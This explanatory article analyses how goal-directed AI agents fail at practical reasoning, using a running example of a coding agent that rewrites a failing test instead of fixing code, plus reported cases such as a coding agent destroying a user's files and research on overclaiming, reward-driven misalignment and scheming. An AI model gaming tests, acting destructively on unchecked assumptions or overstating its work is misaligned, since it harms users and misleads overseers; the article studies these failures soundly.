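# Failures of practical reasoning in goal-directed artificial agents

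## What practical reasoning is, and how an artificial agent does it

Practical reasoning is reasoning that ends in a decision or an action. Philosophers distinguish it from theoretical reasoning, which is about what is true. Since the 1980s, engineers have built software that does a version of both. This software, called an artificial agent, has a goal (something it is trying to bring about or preserve), holds information about its surroundings, and picks actions that it expects to serve the goal. It can go wrong by acting on false information, misidentifying the goal it should pursue, choosing steps that do not serve its goal, or reasoning its way to one action and then taking another. These failures need different remedies, but someone who sees only the bad outcome often cannot tell which occurred.

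A case from software maintenance illustrates the differences. Every night a server rebuilds a company's billing program from the latest code and runs the automated tests. One morning, one test fails. An outside library that the program uses was updated the evening before, and the total on a sample invoice is now one cent lower than the value written in the test. A maintainer tells a software agent that the nightly build is broken and needs repair. The agent can change the billing code to restore the old total, rewrite the test so that the new total passes, or ask the maintainer which total is right.

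### The practical syllogism

An agent reasons theoretically when it asks whether the library update caused the missing cent, and practically when it asks what to do about it. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024) distinguishes the two by what they change: theoretical reasoning modifies beliefs, and practical reasoning modifies intentions. Beliefs and intentions also relate to the facts in opposite ways. If the agent finds the build broken, it has to give up a belief that the build works, but it can keep an intention to repair the build and has to change the build instead.

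The philosopher John Pollock points out in his essay *Planning Agents* that an agent in a complicated world may spend more effort finding out what is true than deciding what to do, even though it needs the facts only to make the decision. The maintenance agent, for example, may open twenty files before it edits one.

The oldest model of practical reasoning comes from Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium*, chapter 7. He writes that someone who grasps the two premises of a theoretical argument thereby grasps its conclusion, whereas the two premises of a practical argument result in an action. For example, I need a covering and a coat is a covering, so I need a coat; I ought to make what I need, so I make a coat. One premise, "of the good", states something worth having, and the other, "of the possible", identifies something within reach that would supply it. The person then reasons backwards to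 find where to start. If there is to be a coat, there must first be B, and B requires A, so the person begins with A.

Aristotle did not coin the name "practical syllogism", and scholars dispute what he meant the model to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) reads it as an account of how a desire, together with the perception of something that would satisfy it, sets any animal moving. Philosophers have traditionally taken it mostly as a model of deliberation, and logicians have tested it as one.

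Practical reasoning does badly as deductive logic. *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning* (Thomason, 2011) discusses an example that the philosopher Anthony Kenny drew from Aristotle. A doctor wants to cure a man. Balanced humors would cure him, warmth would balance the humors, and rubbing would warm him, so the doctor decides to rub him. This argument has the form *P*, *Q → P*, *R → Q*, *S → R*, therefore *S*, which is invalid because *S* is only one way of getting to *P*. The nightly build example has the same form. The agent wants the build to pass. The build will pass if the test passes, and the test will pass if the agent changes the value in it, so the agent decides to change the value. Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is open to challenge, because a patch to the code might work as well and the premises don't cover the other effects of changing the value.

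The logician G. H. von Wright avoided the invalidity by turning each condition into a necessary one, as in "unless the man is heated, his humors will not be balanced." This can make the argument valid, but Thomason objects that the premises become hard to believe, since there is surely more than one way to heat a patient. He thinks reasoning from ends to means resembles heuristic search more than deduction. If he is right, checking a piece of practical reasoning means asking which alternatives the search passed over, as well as whether the premises are true.

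Philosophers also disagree about where practical reasoning ends. In Aristotle's text, the conclusion is an action. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe two narrower views, on which it is an intention or only a belief about what one ought to do. The choice of view affects how we describe the failure of an agent that writes that it ought to ask the maintainer and then rewrites the test. On the narrowest view, the agent reasoned correctly and failed afterward, while on the Aristotelian view its reasoning never reached a conclusion.

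### Ends, means and commitments

Practical reasoning involves choosing an end and finding the means to it. The coat example shows only the second, because the need for a covering is given. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle treats ends as given in general, writing that we "deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor, for example, takes healing as the end and looks for what would produce it, then for what would produce that, and stops when he reaches something he can do at once or something impossible.

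That search is *means-ends inference*, the step from an end and a set of beliefs to an action or plan that is supposed to serve the end. Artificial intelligence researchers have studied it intensively under the name "planning". Thomason (2016), in a longer paper also titled *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, gives the standard example of getting to the airport. The agent knows what actions it can take, what each one requires and brings about, and the relevant features of the current state. It looks for a sequence of actions that leads from this state to one in which it is at the airport.

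The other job is *deliberation about ends*, which means working out what to aim at, what a request is for, and how to weigh competing aims and limits. Aristotle's doctor may not need to do this, but many reasoners do. Thomason describes a factory scheduler who has to meet order dates, keep work from sitting half-finished, use the machines fully and avoid disrupting the shop floor. Sales staff and production managers rank these aims differently, and there may be no single scale of value that reconciles them. The maintenance agent has a milder version of the problem. The maintainer mentioned a broken build, but presumably cares about it because a passing build is some evidence that customers receive correct invoices. The agent may also face constraints, which are limits on how it may pursue an end, such as an instruction not to touch production data.

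(The vocabulary is treacherous. "Deliberation" in Aristotle's sense covers only the search for means. Computer scientists often use the word for the weighing of rival options.)

An agent that did both jobs afresh at every moment would get nothing done. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) address this problem in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Planning research had automated the search for means, and decision theory had explained how to weigh alternatives already identified. Neither properly accounted for the time reasoning takes, during which the world can change and undermine the assumptions behind it. The paper's answer builds on Bratman's philosophical theory of intention. On this theory, an intention is a commitment, not just a strong desire, and its main role is to limit later reasoning.

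Suppose the maintenance agent has settled on patching the code. It must then work out where in the code to make the patch. It rules out options that conflict with the commitment, such as regenerating all the values in the test file, without weighing them. It can also plan its next steps on the assumption that the patch will exist. The plan may stay incomplete for a while. In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a person decides to buy a book but leaves open which route to take and which credit card to use. But the agent must fill in the details in time to carry the plan out, and it must be possible to carry out all its plans together if its beliefs are true.

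Their proposed architecture has a separate component for each task. A means-end reasoner suggests ways to complete existing plans, while an opportunity analyzer suggests options that arise from changes in the environment. A filter discards options incompatible with current plans, and a deliberation process weighs the remaining options and produces new intentions. Because plans rest on incomplete information, an override mechanism runs alongside the filter and can reopen a settled intention. It is hard to decide how sensitive this mechanism should be.

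### The belief-desire-intention agent

Designs of this kind are called belief-desire-intention, or BDI. According to *Planning Agents*, the first working one was the Procedural Reasoning System of 1987. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain why an agent needs all three parts, using the example of a system that manages aircraft arrivals. The system receives wind readings from only some aircraft at some times, so it cannot determine the state of the airspace from any one observation. It therefore needs to keep information between observations. This information makes up its beliefs, which are called beliefs rather than knowledge because some of them may be wrong. The system also has many objectives, which it may not be able to meet all at once, so it needs a record of them and their priorities. This record makes up its desires.

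The third part, the system's intentions, is a record of what it has chosen to do. Conditions can change while the system is still computing a landing sequence or after it has begun to carry one out. Under decision theory, the system would choose again after every change, which uses up time it may not have. An ordinary computer program would carry out its first choice to the end, even if the wind changed. To do something between the two, the system has to remember what it has chosen. Rao and Georgeff relate this scheme to the decision trees of classical decision theory. The probabilities at the chance nodes go into the beliefs, the payoffs at the ends of the paths go into the desires, and the best path goes into the intentions.

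Such an agent runs a loop, which for the nightly build would go roughly as follows. The agent observes an event, the failed test. It updates its beliefs to include that the sample total is a cent low and that the library has a new version. It generates options (patch, rewrite, ask) from its beliefs and desires, weighs them, and adopts one as an intention. To carry out the intention, it searches a plan library, a set of recipes which programmers write in advance in the classic systems, and finds one for repairing code after an update. It executes a step of the recipe, perhaps locating every call to the updated library's rounding function. Then it observes again, drops any intention that it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfill, and repeats the loop.

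Rao (1996) points out that implemented systems have tended to store the three attitudes as data structures. An engineer who wants to know why such an agent rewrote a test can therefore stop the program and look up what the agent believed and what it was committed to.

### One turn of a language-model agent

Many recent agents have no such stores. A language model is a program that continues a given text. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions, taking them through software tools and reading the results. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory.

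At the start of each turn, the harness assembles a text called the *context*. It begins with instructions from the agent's developer or operator, such as that the agent maintains this codebase and must not touch production data. It then describes the available tools, which might include ones for reading files, editing files, running commands and sending messages to the maintainer. It ends with the maintainer's request and a record of everything the agent has done so far.

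The model continues this text. It often reasons first, in this case that the total is a cent low, that the new version of the library may round differently, and that the release notes should show whether it does. It then writes a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs, here a request to read the release notes. The harness, not the model, carries out the call, sometimes after checking that the agent has permission, and appends the result to the context. The next turn starts from this longer text. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. The full record of reasoning, actions and tool results is the run's *trajectory*.

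ReAct, an early design for such agents, mixes reasoning with tool calls in one stream of output. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) credits ReAct with making an agent's reasoning open to inspection. However, a reader can inspect only the text, which is not sorted into beliefs, desires and intentions.

It still makes sense to speak of all three, because the older definitions identified each by its role. Rao and Georgeff allowed beliefs to take the form of a variable, a database, a set of logical expressions or some other data structure. A belief is information about the world that the agent treats as true when it chooses, and using the word doesn't imply that the agent has experiences. In a language-model agent, this information is mainly in the context and in the model's numerical parameters. The context holds details such as the change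 to rounding described in the release notes. The parameters, fixed during training, carry general information about how libraries behave, some of it possibly out of date. One of the agent's ends comes from the request, and others may come from the operator's instructions. Training also leaves the model with tendencies that nobody specified for this job, such as a tendency to make failing tests pass. A plan may be an explicit to-do list in the context or in a file, or just a sentence of reasoning that announces the next two steps. Sometimes there is only the next tool call.

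This arrangement lets the agent write its own plan for a problem that no programmer foresaw, which the classic plan library could not do, but it makes beliefs and commitments harder to keep fixed. Lawton and colleagues describe the context as a bounded working memory and argue that the model has to derive its earlier beliefs again from the text each time it needs them. Suppose the agent establishes on its third turn that a tax rule requires the old rounding. By the fortieth turn, that finding is one sentence among thousands, if the harness has not trimmed it to save space, and the model may not use it. The model may also fail to keep its commitments. Bratman's filter would have discarded an option that conflicted with the plan, but a plan in the context constrains later choices only to the extent that the model's later output follows it.

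How much this matters in practice is less clear. Lawton and colleagues hold that the weakness comes from the architecture and that larger models will not remove it. They calculate that an agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 30-step task about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). They acknowledge that this assumes no external structure catches the errors. A maintenance agent that reruns the tests after each edit has such a structure for any error the tests can detect. Their remedy is to put the explicit stores back, saving facts under names and giving the current intention a checkable completion condition. Using Qwen3-8B, a small model, the resulting agent answered 9.4 percent of 53 questions from the GAIA benchmark in a single pass. They identify unreliable web search and ineffective tool use as the main bottleneck. This result does not settle how much the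 architectural weakness matters for stronger models.

The difference between text and mechanism is clearest in constraints. The operator of the maintenance agent could write in its instructions that it must not edit tests without approval, but the model would then weigh that rule along with the rest of its context, including the request to repair the build. The operator could instead set the harness to refuse any edit to the test files. The agent then could not change them through the editing tool, however it reasoned about the rule.

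## What counts as a failure of practical reasoning

Suppose the maintenance agent reads the release notes, concludes that the library update probably broke the billing code, and patches the code. The next day the maintainer learns that a new tax rule requires the lower total, so the test was outdated and the patch must be removed. On another night the agent rewrites the test without investigating, and the new total happens to be right. The agent reasoned badly only in the second case, even though the result was better.

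A failure of practical reasoning is a defect in how an agent arrives at its action. The defect can lie in the agent's beliefs, in its goal, in its inference from these to a conclusion, or in the step from that conclusion to action. Whether the action turns out well is a separate matter, because the outcome depends partly on facts the agent could not have found out. The course notes *rational agents* state that rationality "does not demand omniscience."

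### The expected-value standard

To judge a decision without waiting for its result, one needs a standard that draws only on what the agent could know at the time. The usual choice is *expected value*, which philosophers and economists call expected utility. Fabiano, RobertM and colleagues, in *Expected utility*, define it as the sum of the utilities of an action's possible consequences, each weighted by its probability. For an action *a* and possible states of the world *s*:

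EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × V(*a*, *s*)

P(*s*) is the probability of the state, and V(*a*, *s*) is the value of taking the action in that state. An agent that meets the standard takes the action with the highest sum.

Suppose the nightly build can be in one of two states. Either the update broke the billing code, or the code is fine and the test is outdated. Given the agent's evidence, the probability that the code is broken is 0.7. The values represent what the maintainer cares about, on an arbitrary scale.

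| Action | Code is broken (0.7) | Test is outdated (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the code | 10 | −2 | 6.4 |
| Rewrite the test | −20 | 10 | −11 |
| Ask the maintainer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Patching is narrowly the best option. Rewriting a test that was right is the worst error, because it hides a fault that then reaches customers' invoices. A needless patch does little harm, since it only brings back last week's total. Asking the maintainer leads to the right repair whether or not the test was right, but it takes up part of their morning.

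The patch will still be the wrong repair on about three nights in ten. Grading the agent by its result on one of those nights would penalize a sound decision and give full marks to an agent that rewrites every failing test. A reader could distinguish the two agents by their averages over many nights, 6.4 and −11, but an incident report usually covers one night.

The ranking depends on the probability the agent assigns to the code being broken. Patching beats asking only when this probability exceeds two thirds, and rewriting beats asking only when it is below about 0.13. Between these values, the agent should ask. At 0.5, asking is worth 6 and patching is worth 4, so an agent that never considers asking will patch and lose 2. Asking is worth 6 in the table rather than 10 because 4 is deducted for the maintainer's time. At 0.7, a free and certain answer would raise the agent's expected value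 from 6.4 to 10, a gain of 3.6, which is slightly less than that deduction.

Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it faces four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Infinite value is unlikely to come up in a billing program, but the other three might. Wrong invoices and interrupted mornings may have no common scale. If the evidence supports only "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8", patching is worth anything from 5.2 to 7.6, and comparing expected utilities no longer settles whether to patch or ask. A cautious agent might also prefer a certain 6 to a gamble that averages 6.4. So it would be rash to call an agent defective for asking. But none of these challenges justifies the rewrite,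 which is worse than asking across that whole range of probabilities and has the worst possible outcome of the three options.

An agent can meet the standard without doing the calculations, because the table is a way of judging the choice. A quick habit that reliably leads to the patch would pass. Russell and Subramanian (1995) describe an ideal they call calculative rationality, under which an agent eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. They think this ideal has limited value in practice, because the actual behavior of such systems is "absurdly far from being rational." If an agent takes until Thursday to work out the perfect response to Monday's failed build, the response comes too late to help.

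### Four ways to a rewritten test

Suppose the maintainer finds that the agent has rewritten the test. On the available evidence, rewriting the test was worth 17.4 less than patching. The agent could have come to rewrite it in at least four ways.

The agent may have had a false belief. It skimmed the release notes, misread a line about rounding, and put the probability of broken code at 0.1. Rewriting the test then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7, against 6 for asking and −0.8 for patching. (Strictly, 0.1 is a poor estimate and not a falsehood, but an agent that acts on it is treating "the test is outdated" as true.) The arithmetic is right, and the agent wants what the maintainer wants. If the release notes had themselves been wrong, so that any careful reader would have arrived at 0.1, the agent would have held the same false belief and rewritten the test, but it would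 have reasoned well from bad information. The maintainer gets a bad test in both cases, but the agent is defective only in the first, because it misread the notes.

The agent may instead have had the wrong goal. It correctly believed that the code was probably broken, but its goal assigned a score of 10 if the test passed tonight and 0 otherwise. Changing the number in the test is certain to make it pass, so that option scores 10. If a patch has a 1 percent chance of failing to restore the old total, patching has an expected score of 9.9. Asking the maintainer scores 0, because the test keeps failing until the maintainer answers. The probability that the code is broken does not affect any of these scores.

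A third agent has the right probability and wants correct invoices, but draws a faulty inference. It rightly believes that correct code passes the test, but infers from this that making the test pass will make the code correct. Rewriting the test is the quickest way to make it pass. Thomason's point that practical syllogisms are deductively invalid does not justify this inference. Rubbing the patient is one way of warming him, whereas editing a number in a test file does not change the billing code, and the agent knows that the two are separate.

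Finally, the agent may reason soundly and then do something else. It writes that the code is probably broken and that it will patch the code, but its next tool call edits the test. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) measures the value an agent loses when it departs from the best action under its own beliefs and values, as estimated from the model's internals and its choices. Here the loss is 6.4 − (−11) = 17.4. The loss is zero for the agent that misread the release notes, because rewriting was the best action at 0.1, and for the agent that cared only about a passing test. The agent with the faulty inference also loses 17.4, so this measure cannot distinguish a bad inference from a failure to act on a conclusion.

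The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether an agent ought to have an attitude from whether that attitude coheres with the agent's other attitudes. An agent with a false belief or a wrong end can be perfectly coherent, and decision theory alone does not count it as irrational. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes that theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. So to find out whether the agent should have acted differently, one has to apply the expected-value standard with the probabilities that the evidence supports and the values that the task calls for. One then has to apply it again with the agent's own probabilities and values to find out whether the agent failed by its own standards.

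Failing on one's own terms is a defect whether or not the end is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* reports a similar argument from the philosopher Stephen Darwall that someone who doesn't take the means they believe necessary to their end may not be ignoring any reason to take them, but still violates a requirement of coherence. If an agent tried to conceal an overcharge and bungled it, its reasoning would be faulty even though we would be glad it failed.

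*Rational agents* defines rationality purely in terms of behavior, so by its definition all four agents committed the same failure. That definition works for scoring agents but doesn't help much in repairing them. The agent that misread the release notes needs the correct information, which would make no difference to an agent whose only goal is a passing test.

Similar failures occur in practice. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, classifies more than 3,600 records of failed runs. Its categories include agents that redefined the goal from the outset, agents that applied wrong beliefs in their reasoning, and agents that submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that it was wrong. The last category comes closest to departing from a sound conclusion, though an agent might also submit a bad answer because its only goal is to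 finish. A language model assigned the labels, which were consistent, with almost perfect agreement from one run to the next (κ = 0.928). To check their accuracy, people reviewed random subsets and revised the criteria until they found no systematic disagreement.

### Where a false belief ends and a faulty inference begins

Suppose the agent reads in an old README that the billing program takes its rounding rule from the test file. It believes this and changes the value in the test to correct the invoices. From outside, this looks just like the agent that reasoned backwards from passing tests to correct code. But if the README were accurate, changing the test file would be a sensible way to fix the invoices. The agent reasoned well from a false belief, and deleting one sentence from the README would fix the problem.

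A mistake about what an action does counts as a false belief, and an inference is faulty only if it fails given the agent's own beliefs. The test is whether the action would serve the agent's end if everything it believed before drawing the inference were true. In the README case it would, so the error was a false belief. The agent that reasoned backwards started from true beliefs, but its rewrite still did nothing for the invoices. Its inference was faulty, and more information about the billing program would not have helped it.

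The rule needs some care with long runs, because a faulty inference leaves a false belief behind. If the agent writes on turn five that a passing test makes the code correct, and acts on that sentence on turn twenty, the failure of reasoning occurred on turn five. A language model might instead have absorbed that belief in training, in which case the rule classes it as a false belief rather than a failure of reasoning. The trajectory could read the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes tests that change one thing at a time.

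Some researchers judge an agent's reasoning by a standard that doesn't depend on its beliefs. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, distinguish models that have learned the wrong values from models that have the right values but fail to maximize them. They measure the second failure as the difference in utility between the model's answers and a perfectly rational counterpart's. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, they give the counterpart a score of 1 because it would answer correctly. A model that answers incorrectly because it lacks a fact therefore counts as irrational.

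Conversation has no answer key, so they use a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as a stand-in for the rational counterpart. On one set of prompts, the stand-in scored 0.713 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a far smaller model, scored 0.492. The difference is a useful estimate of how much better the answers could have been, but it doesn't separate faulty reasoning from ignorance, since some of it presumably reflects things the smaller model doesn't know.

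### Mistakes and misalignment

Writers on AI safety tend to divide failures into two kinds, though not always in the same place. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, distinguish *mistakes of intention*, which concern an agent's goals or the limits on how it may pursue them, from *instrumental mistakes*, which come from false beliefs or a poor grasp of consequences. Caring only about a passing test and disregarding a rule against editing tests are both mistakes of intention. Trusting the old README is an instrumental mistake, a classification that agrees with the boundary rule.

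They separate instrumental mistakes from mistakes of intention partly for a practical reason. A designer could eliminate instrumental mistakes by supplying the factual knowledge by hand, and then study the agent's moral reasoning on its own. They also argue that better knowledge won't remove mistakes of intention, because any goal, such as "repair the build", can be interpreted in ways that fit its wording but that we would still reject.

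However, the scheme has gaps because it attributes every mistake to either the part of the agent that holds obligations or the part that holds facts. An agent can have the right obligations and facts and still wrongly infer that code is correct because it passes its tests, or reach the right conclusion and then edit the wrong file.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) divides failures by what the system knows. It uses *misalignment* for cases where an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developers, and *mistake* for cases where the system causes harm without knowing it. In one of its examples of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

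Shah and colleagues define "knowing" very broadly. Harm counts as misalignment if it has an *intrinsic* reason, a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the reason into words. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the surroundings, as when a system jokes about death with no way to tell that the user is at a funeral. They also describe a stock-trading system whose training rewards profit and punishes insider trading only when someone detects it. Such training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, and they class that system as misaligned.

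The same false belief can be a mistake or misalignment under their distinction, depending on its cause. Suppose the maintenance agent puts the probability of broken code at 0.1. This is a mistake if the cause was wrong release notes, but misalignment if the cause was training that rewarded passing tests and so taught the agent that failing tests are usually outdated. In the second case, the agent's end is still correct invoices. An agent can therefore be misaligned while having the right end, and the label does not identify the faulty step in its reasoning.

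The faulty inference is harder to place. A habit of reasoning backwards is intrinsic because it is a feature of the model. But Shah and colleagues also attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information, and a poor reasoner lacks a capability. This is probably not a problem for their scheme, since they say that their categories overlap and are meant to group harms by remedy. They recommend addressing mistakes with more capable systems, checks that verify an action before it takes effect, and gradual deployment. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training, and monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

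Other authors use "misalignment" more loosely. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies it to any tool call that departs from the user's request, including a call to the right tool with a wrong parameter. In one example, a user asks an agent to request $30 and the agent proposes to send money instead. *The Shadow Self* (2026) notes a line of research on "capability-driven" value misalignment, a category that includes hallucination. When the word appears in an incident report, readers can't assume that anyone has shown that the agent had a bad aim.

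*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into bias and variance (error = bias² + variance) without requiring a view about what the agent knew. Bias is going wrong in the same way each time, which the paper associates with consistently pursuing the wrong objective. Variance is inconsistency between attempts, and failures dominated by it resemble industrial accidents. The split is easy to apply to repeated runs of a task such as a nightly build. But an agent might rewrite a test on every run either because it trusts an outdated README or because it cares only about passing tests. High bias is therefore weak evidence of a wrong goal until a stable false belief has been ruled out.

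### Whether there is a fact about an agent's goals

All these classifications assume that an artificial agent has an identifiable end. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first criticize the behavioral approach, which attributes a goal to a system to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its actions. They give the example of a mouse in a maze. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, and a mouse that wants cheese looks like one that is wandering. If there is cheese, the mouse's path may fit many goals equally well, such as getting that particular cheese, getting any cheese, or only ending its hunger.

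Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different internal arrangements can produce the same goal-directed behavior. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

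The experiment is the weaker part of the case, because the raw weights of a network that sorts data points are very different from what an agent does during a task. The cheese problem is more serious, and it also applies to the nightly build. When the agent patches the code, it might be aiming for correct invoices, a passing build, or a satisfied maintainer.

The usual reply is that an attribution is justified if it helps predict behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this approach the *intentional stance*, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires because that is the most effective way to predict what it will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the stance is a practical strategy and implies nothing about the system's real nature. On this view, the rival descriptions of the maintenance agent differ wherever they predict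 different actions. Suppose that all the tests pass one night, but a log shows that the program charged a customer twice. The agent should report the error if its end is correct invoices, but it has nothing left to do if its end is a passing build.

Rajcic and Søgaard partly agree. They are open to treating measures of goal-directedness as useful heuristics, provided that researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them only in suitable settings. It is still disputed whether there is anything more to having a goal, but a maintainer doesn't need to settle that to prevent the next bad rewrite.

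In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B the task of reaching a goal square in a grid. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal wherever the goal was. The description "trying to reach the goal square" predicts most of what the model does, but it leaves out some pull toward keys. In grids with a useless key, the model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward it.

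Prediction works poorly when an agent's beliefs and end are both in doubt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we are fairly sure of its drives, such as feeding and fleeing. We are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its ends. The rewritten test is equally consistent with an agent that wants correct invoices and thinks the test is outdated, and with one that knows the code is broken and wants only a passing test.

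An independent estimate of the agent's beliefs would help identify the cause of a failure. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity and checked the model's wrong moves against it. On average, 57.9 percent of the wrong moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been accurate. A false belief about the grid would explain those moves, but an observer who saw only the moves might have attributed them to a weak commitment to the goal. The figure probably somewhat overstates how many wrong moves false beliefs explain, because open grids often have more than one optimal move and some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck.

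Researchers sometimes describe what a model wanted or knew without enough evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", finds that many studies use mental language that their results don't support. One example it gives is "Language models often know when they are being evaluated", a paper in which researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether the transcripts came from an evaluation. A correct answer doesn't show that a model considers whether it is being evaluated when nobody asks. Similarly, saying that an agent wanted a test to pass adds nothing to saying that it made the test pass, unless it helps predict what the agent would do in other situations.

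## Acting on false beliefs

A false belief is easier to confirm than the other failures that could lead the maintenance agent to rewrite a test, because it concerns something outside the agent. People can look up whether the library changed its rounding, but not whether the agent really wants correct invoices. They then have to find out whether the agent relied on the belief and how it came to hold it.

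### The Gemini CLI deletion

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta reported that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, had destroyed his files. Gupta is not a developer and was experimenting with AI-written code, according to a Mashable report quoted by Slashdot. He had asked the agent to move the files from some earlier experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

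*Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, attributes the loss of a user's files to events that began with one failed command. According to a news article reproduced in the database, the user, Gupta, asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in. The agent correctly replied that it could not do this from inside the folder, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder, but the command failed. The agent carried on as if the folder existed and issued a series of move commands, which overwrote all but one of the files.

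Moving files can destroy them if the destination is not an existing folder, because the computer commonly treats the destination as a new name for the file. The first file would then have been renamed "anuraag_xyz project", and each later file would have taken the same name and replaced the one before it. This would explain why one file survived.

Gupta couldn't find the new folder on his desktop. After several failed searches, the agent told him that it had lost his data and that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". Attempts to undo the moves reportedly failed too.

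Nearly all of this rests on Gupta's own account. The AI Incident Database reports that the tool "allegedly" proceeded as if the folder existed, and describes the session log that Gupta posted as "purported". The agent's confession is weak corroboration, because the model wrote it after the loss, as a guess about what its earlier commands had done. The confession also doesn't establish how the false belief arose. If `mkdir` printed an error, the agent misread it. If `mkdir` printed nothing, the agent assumed the command had succeeded, and it would have had to check whether the folder existed, since reading the output more carefully would not have revealed the failure.

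### How agents come to hold false beliefs

An agent can fail to examine some of the relevant evidence at all. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve current models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, that were small enough to fit in each model's context. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The real gaps were larger, because the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. An agent that concludes from such a review that a billing service is secure is assuming that the files it skipped are secure.

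An agent can also misread the evidence it gathers. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to create a shared folder at `/srv/shared`. It first tried using `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The message means that the program is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command told the computer to create the folder without `sudo` and, if that worked, to use `sudo` to add a group of users. The same message appeared. Since the computer would have reached the second half only if the first had succeeded, the message was evidence that the folder now existed. The agent took it as further proof that it lacked permission, and built everything in a different place.

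In another example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it, and the command printed nothing. The agent assumed that it had moved and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. It found out only at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository and got an error because it was not in one. Checking for an error code at step 2 might not have helped. If the search found no repository, the command as written would have left the agent in the same folder and still counted as a success. The agent needed to check which folder it was in.

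Some beliefs are true when the agent forms them but false by the time it uses them. The maintenance agent might read a file on its fifth turn and edit it on its thirtieth, after a colleague has changed it. What a model learned in training can go out of date in the same way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, found agents assuming that the version of a library in use had a feature it lacked. A model could easily make this mistake if most of what it had read about the library described another version.

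Finally, an agent can have accurate information about one thing and apply it to another. In *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), agents doing file management often lost track of which folder they were in and carried out the right operation in the wrong place. This accounted for 23 percent of GPT-4.1's failures on those tasks (3 of 13), 29 percent of GPT-4.1 mini's and 10 percent of o3's. These are older models, and the counts are small.

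False beliefs about what a command will affect are dangerous because the command still works. A company's test database usually has the same tables as its production database, so a maintenance agent that deletes last month's invoices from production by mistake gets the same confirmation as it would from the test database. Windows junctions, which are folders that point to other folders, can cause a similar problem. An agent may correctly believe that it is deleting a temporary folder, but if that folder contains a junction and the deletion tool follows it, the agent also deletes files stored elsewhere.

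### False beliefs and unjustified ones

A false belief is unjustified only if the agent's evidence did not support it, so the maintenance agent was not at fault when the release notes were wrong. A faulty tool can mislead an agent in the same way. In one set of tasks that Song and colleagues studied, agents retrieved patients' medical records with a tool that returned only some of the records by default. The agents often did not know this and based decisions on incomplete histories. If the tool's description mentioned the limit, the agents should have asked for the remaining records. If nothing they could see mentioned it, they had good reason to think the history was complete, and the defect was in the tool.

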